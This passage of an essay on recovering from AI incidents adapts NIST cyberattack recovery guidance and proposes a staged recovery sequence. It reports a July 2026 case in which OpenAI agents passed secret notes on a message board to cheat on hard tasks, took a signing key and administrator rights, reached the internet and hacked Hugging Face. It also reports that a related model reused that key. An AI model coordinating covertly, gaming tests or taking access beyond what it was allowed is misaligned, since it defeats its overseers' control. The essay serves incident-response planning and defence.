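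Guidance on cyberattacks is much closer to what recovery from an AI incident requires. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), also published by NIST, assumes an intruder that wants to stay. It recommends that before recovery begins in earnest, investigators have a basic idea of what the intruder wants, or an expert's confirmation that nobody can tell. They should also be highly confident that they know how the intruder keeps its access, or that it does not intend to keep it. Starting sooner may warn the intruder.

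### Where an AI incident differs

*The hazard may be hard to remove.* Unlike a flood, an intruder may return if the cleanup misses a single account. Bartock and colleagues cover this problem thoroughly. The agents of July 2026 added a complication because they had the signing key and so, OpenAI explains, did not need to keep a program running on the server.

The guidance on when to end a recovery also needs changing. Bartock and colleagues accept that an organisation often can't check everything, such as every stored machine image, so they allow it to declare the recovery over once it has automatic detection in place for whatever it missed. This is sensible for ordinary malicious software on a company's own network, but tools on that network wouldn't detect someone running a stored copy of a dangerous model elsewhere.

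*The date the incident began is uncertain.* The date of a fire is known, so the last good backup is easy to identify. OpenAI's records contain several possible starting dates, spread over more than two months.

*The fault may lie in trained behaviour.* Bartock and colleagues list technical steps that include restoring backups, installing patches, replacing altered files and changing passwords. Restoring a backup can sometimes repair a model too, as it did when Anthropic went back three days in February. The other steps don't change what a model has learned. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the July incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's repairs therefore include new training. The company says it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

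*The repair tools may be models similar to the system they check.* OpenAI tested its training environment with its own models before the October restart, and METR relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read its evidence. Ordinary guidance covers compromised tools. Bartock and colleagues, for example, warn that an intruder can hide behind an authorised management program. But a model can share a blind spot with the system it is checking even if nobody has tampered with either. Hugging Face unintentionally reduced this risk by using a model from another developer.

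*Successors may inherit the fault.* A server bought to replace one lost in a fire inherits nothing from it, but a new model may have learned from the one it replaces. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped work on models derived from IM1. It also plans stronger filters for training data written by other models, and tests for internal models that serve as teachers. A search only for copies of IM1 would have missed the model that reused the signing key on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, the product OpenAI was about to release, but had different later training.

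Containment causes damage. Firefighters may ruin a carpet, but a wide shutdown of an AI service could do more harm than the incident itself. Everyone who depends on the service then has a reason to want it restarted early, and a recovery time objective adds pressure. Suppose a hospital has promised to restore its AI system within four hours, but the investigation needs eleven days. Staff must either miss the target or restart the system before anyone understands what went wrong. The hospital should apply the target to its own service, which people can run without the AI, and set no deadline for restoring the model.

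Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. He gives priority to food, medicines and backup power. The same preparation should also make leaders more willing to keep the shutdown going until the threat is gone.

### A recovery point of 68 days

The July 2026 case shows how badly ordinary planning handles an uncertain start. If OpenAI had responded to the alarm on 19 July by returning everything to its state just before 12 May, when an agent first left a message for the others, it would have discarded 68 days of work. OpenAI instead rebuilt the affected systems and locked away the model.

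An ordinary recovery point objective is often a few hours. Sixty-eight days is 408 times what a company would lose under a four-hour objective.

Making backups more often would hardly have helped. If the trouble began *T* days before anyone acted, and the company makes a backup every *b* days, it can lose at most *T* + *b* days. With *T* at 68, that maximum is 69 days with daily backups and just over 68 with hourly ones. Acting sooner would have helped far more. If OpenAI had acted on the alarm of 27 June, it would have lost 46 days, and if it had acted on what a team saw around 26 May, about 14.

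Old backups also have to exist. A company that deletes backups after 30 days would have had none from before 19 June, and by then the trouble had already begun.

The choice of 12 May is itself open to dispute:

| Date | Event | Days lost by 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known unplanned file on the server | 90 |
| 7 May | The origin that OpenAI staff later gave in public | 73 |
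| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others | 68 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | 54 |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights | 23 |

These dates come from OpenAI, except for 7 May. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported that two OpenAI employees gave that date at a security conference. They may have meant the failed break-in that the company's report places on 8 May. No outsider has settled the matter. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July.

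A developer could roll back different systems to different dates. The server's settings might only need to go back to the last day before agents gained administrator rights, which would undo 23 days of changes. Models that trained while agents had the message board would need a much earlier date. OpenAI began training its new research models during May and June, so going back to 12 May could have erased most or all of IM1's reinforcement learning. Documents that no agent could reach could stay as they are. A developer can only choose separate dates if it has kept records of which systems and models touched which data.

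Even 20 April might not be early enough for the model. The first sign on one server appeared that day, but the habit of cheating on hard tasks could have formed earlier, in a model that IM1 was built on. When a fault comes from training, the last known good state has to be found by testing old versions, because it can't be identified by date.

### What good security practice already covers

A security manager could reasonably object that little of this is new. The SolarWinds spies were inside their victims' networks for most of a year before anyone noticed, and they resisted removal. Operators of industrial plants have long known that a response can do harm. *Incident response in process automation* (Koelemij, 2026) argues that a badly executed response can complete the damage a cyberattack began, so staff must keep the physical process safe while they remove the intruder. In May, NIST (2026)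 published draft guidance on response and recovery for industrial control systems.

The restricted state that Gruetzemacher proposes for computers returning to service also has a precedent. Open Security Architecture's *CP-12 Safe Mode*, a copy of a standard security control, describes systems that allow only certain operations when something goes wrong, and gives nuclear power stations and air traffic control as examples.

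Existing guidance might even have prevented the restart of 7 July. In 2016, Bartock and colleagues advised responders to understand the full extent of an event before recovery, but OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board. On that reading, following this advice would have helped OpenAI more than new advice.

But if the leaders had known about the message board, deleted it and closed every route the agents had used, they would have met both of the guide's conditions, because they would have known what the agents wanted, which was to pass the test, and how the agents had kept their access. They could still have given the same model the same impossible tasks. The guide is about keeping an intruder out, whereas OpenAI was about to let this one back in because it was the company's own model and the tests existed to measure it.

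The trained fault and its inheritance by later models therefore remain differences despite the objection. The objection applies in part to the problem with repair tools. Security staff already know not to trust a compromised scanner, but they have less experience with a tool that shares a weakness with its target, or with a suspect model that may recognise the test. The other three differences are mostly matters of degree. Somani and colleagues take a similar view of containment, calling ordinary safeguards such as firewalls essential but possibly insufficient.

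This division is useful for deciding who needs a new plan. A hospital that buys an AI service can mostly rely on its existing plans, as long as they include a way to work without the AI. The developer needs additional procedures for testing a model, tracing related models and deciding whether to run it again.

### A staged sequence for recovery

The sequence below combines steps that worked in some of the cases with steps whose absence caused trouble in others. Nobody has tried the whole sequence. Bartock and colleagues recommend clear exit criteria for each stage of a recovery, and they expect an occasional step backwards.

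| Stage | Test for entering it | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contain the system and preserve evidence | A serious alarm that staff cannot show to be false within a set time | If harm continues, widen the containment |
| 2. Find the extent and the cause | The harm has stopped, and investigators have copies of the evidence | New activity: return to 1 |
| 3. Neutralise the threat | Staff can list the copies, credentials and related models, and can explain what the system was trying to do | Another copy or way in turns up: return to 2 |
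| 4. Restore services without the suspect model | A search with independent tools finds nothing left, and the software comes from sources the AI could not have altered | A restored machine shows signs of the AI: return to 1 |
| 5. Repair and test the model in isolation | Staff can reproduce the fault in a locked environment | The repair fails for a reason nobody can explain: return to 2 |
| 6. Restart a small part of the work | The model passes tests set in advance, under the conditions that provoked the fault, and someone outside the repair team approves | The model crosses a forbidden boundary: return to 1 |
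| 7. Resume normal operation | An agreed number of clean runs at increasing scale | Any recurrence: return to 1, then to 3 for a reinfection or 5 for a relapse |

Evidence belongs in the first stage because containment can destroy it. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal posted for criticism, recommends spending the first six hours preserving evidence before anyone tries to interpret it. Six hours is too long to wait to contain a system that is still doing harm, but staff can often cut a machine's connections without switching it off.

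Services return before the model does, so that the people who need them do not have to wait for the slowest part of the work. A hospital could reach the fourth stage within a day and stay there for months. After a wide shutdown, the authorities could restore power before this stage if they kept the networks apart.

OpenAI's case-by-case restarts after 19 July resemble the sixth stage. OpenAI did not automatically clear even its less risky hacking tests. It is also setting severity thresholds for misbehavior in training, which would determine whether staff contain the model at once, correct the problem during the run or correct it before the next one. Such thresholds are easier to apply if staff agree on them before a restart, when nobody has a run to protect yet.

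Under this sequence, OpenAI would have stayed at the second stage in early July, because nobody in charge of the repair could have listed what the agents had done on the server. The company would also have had to go back on 29 July, when staff found a version of the model that they had missed six days earlier. A minor fault can move through the stages much faster. With GPT-4o, OpenAI could contain the update and restore the service in one step by bringing back the previous version, then investigate the cause without hurrying.

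Going back should require less approval than going forward. Any member of the team should be able to order a return on reasonable suspicion, but a named person who has seen the evidence should have to approve moving on. A false alarm would delay the work by some days, which a developer can plan for. If people have to prove their case before anyone will stop, they are likely to stay quiet.

After a real loss of control, responders might never pass the test for the third stage, because nobody could list every copy of a model that had spread abroad. They would then have to restore services in separate sections with few connections between them, as grid operators do with islands of power, and watch each section before joining it to the next. Services could return this way while the search for copies continued, but responders might have to cut off any section again at short notice.
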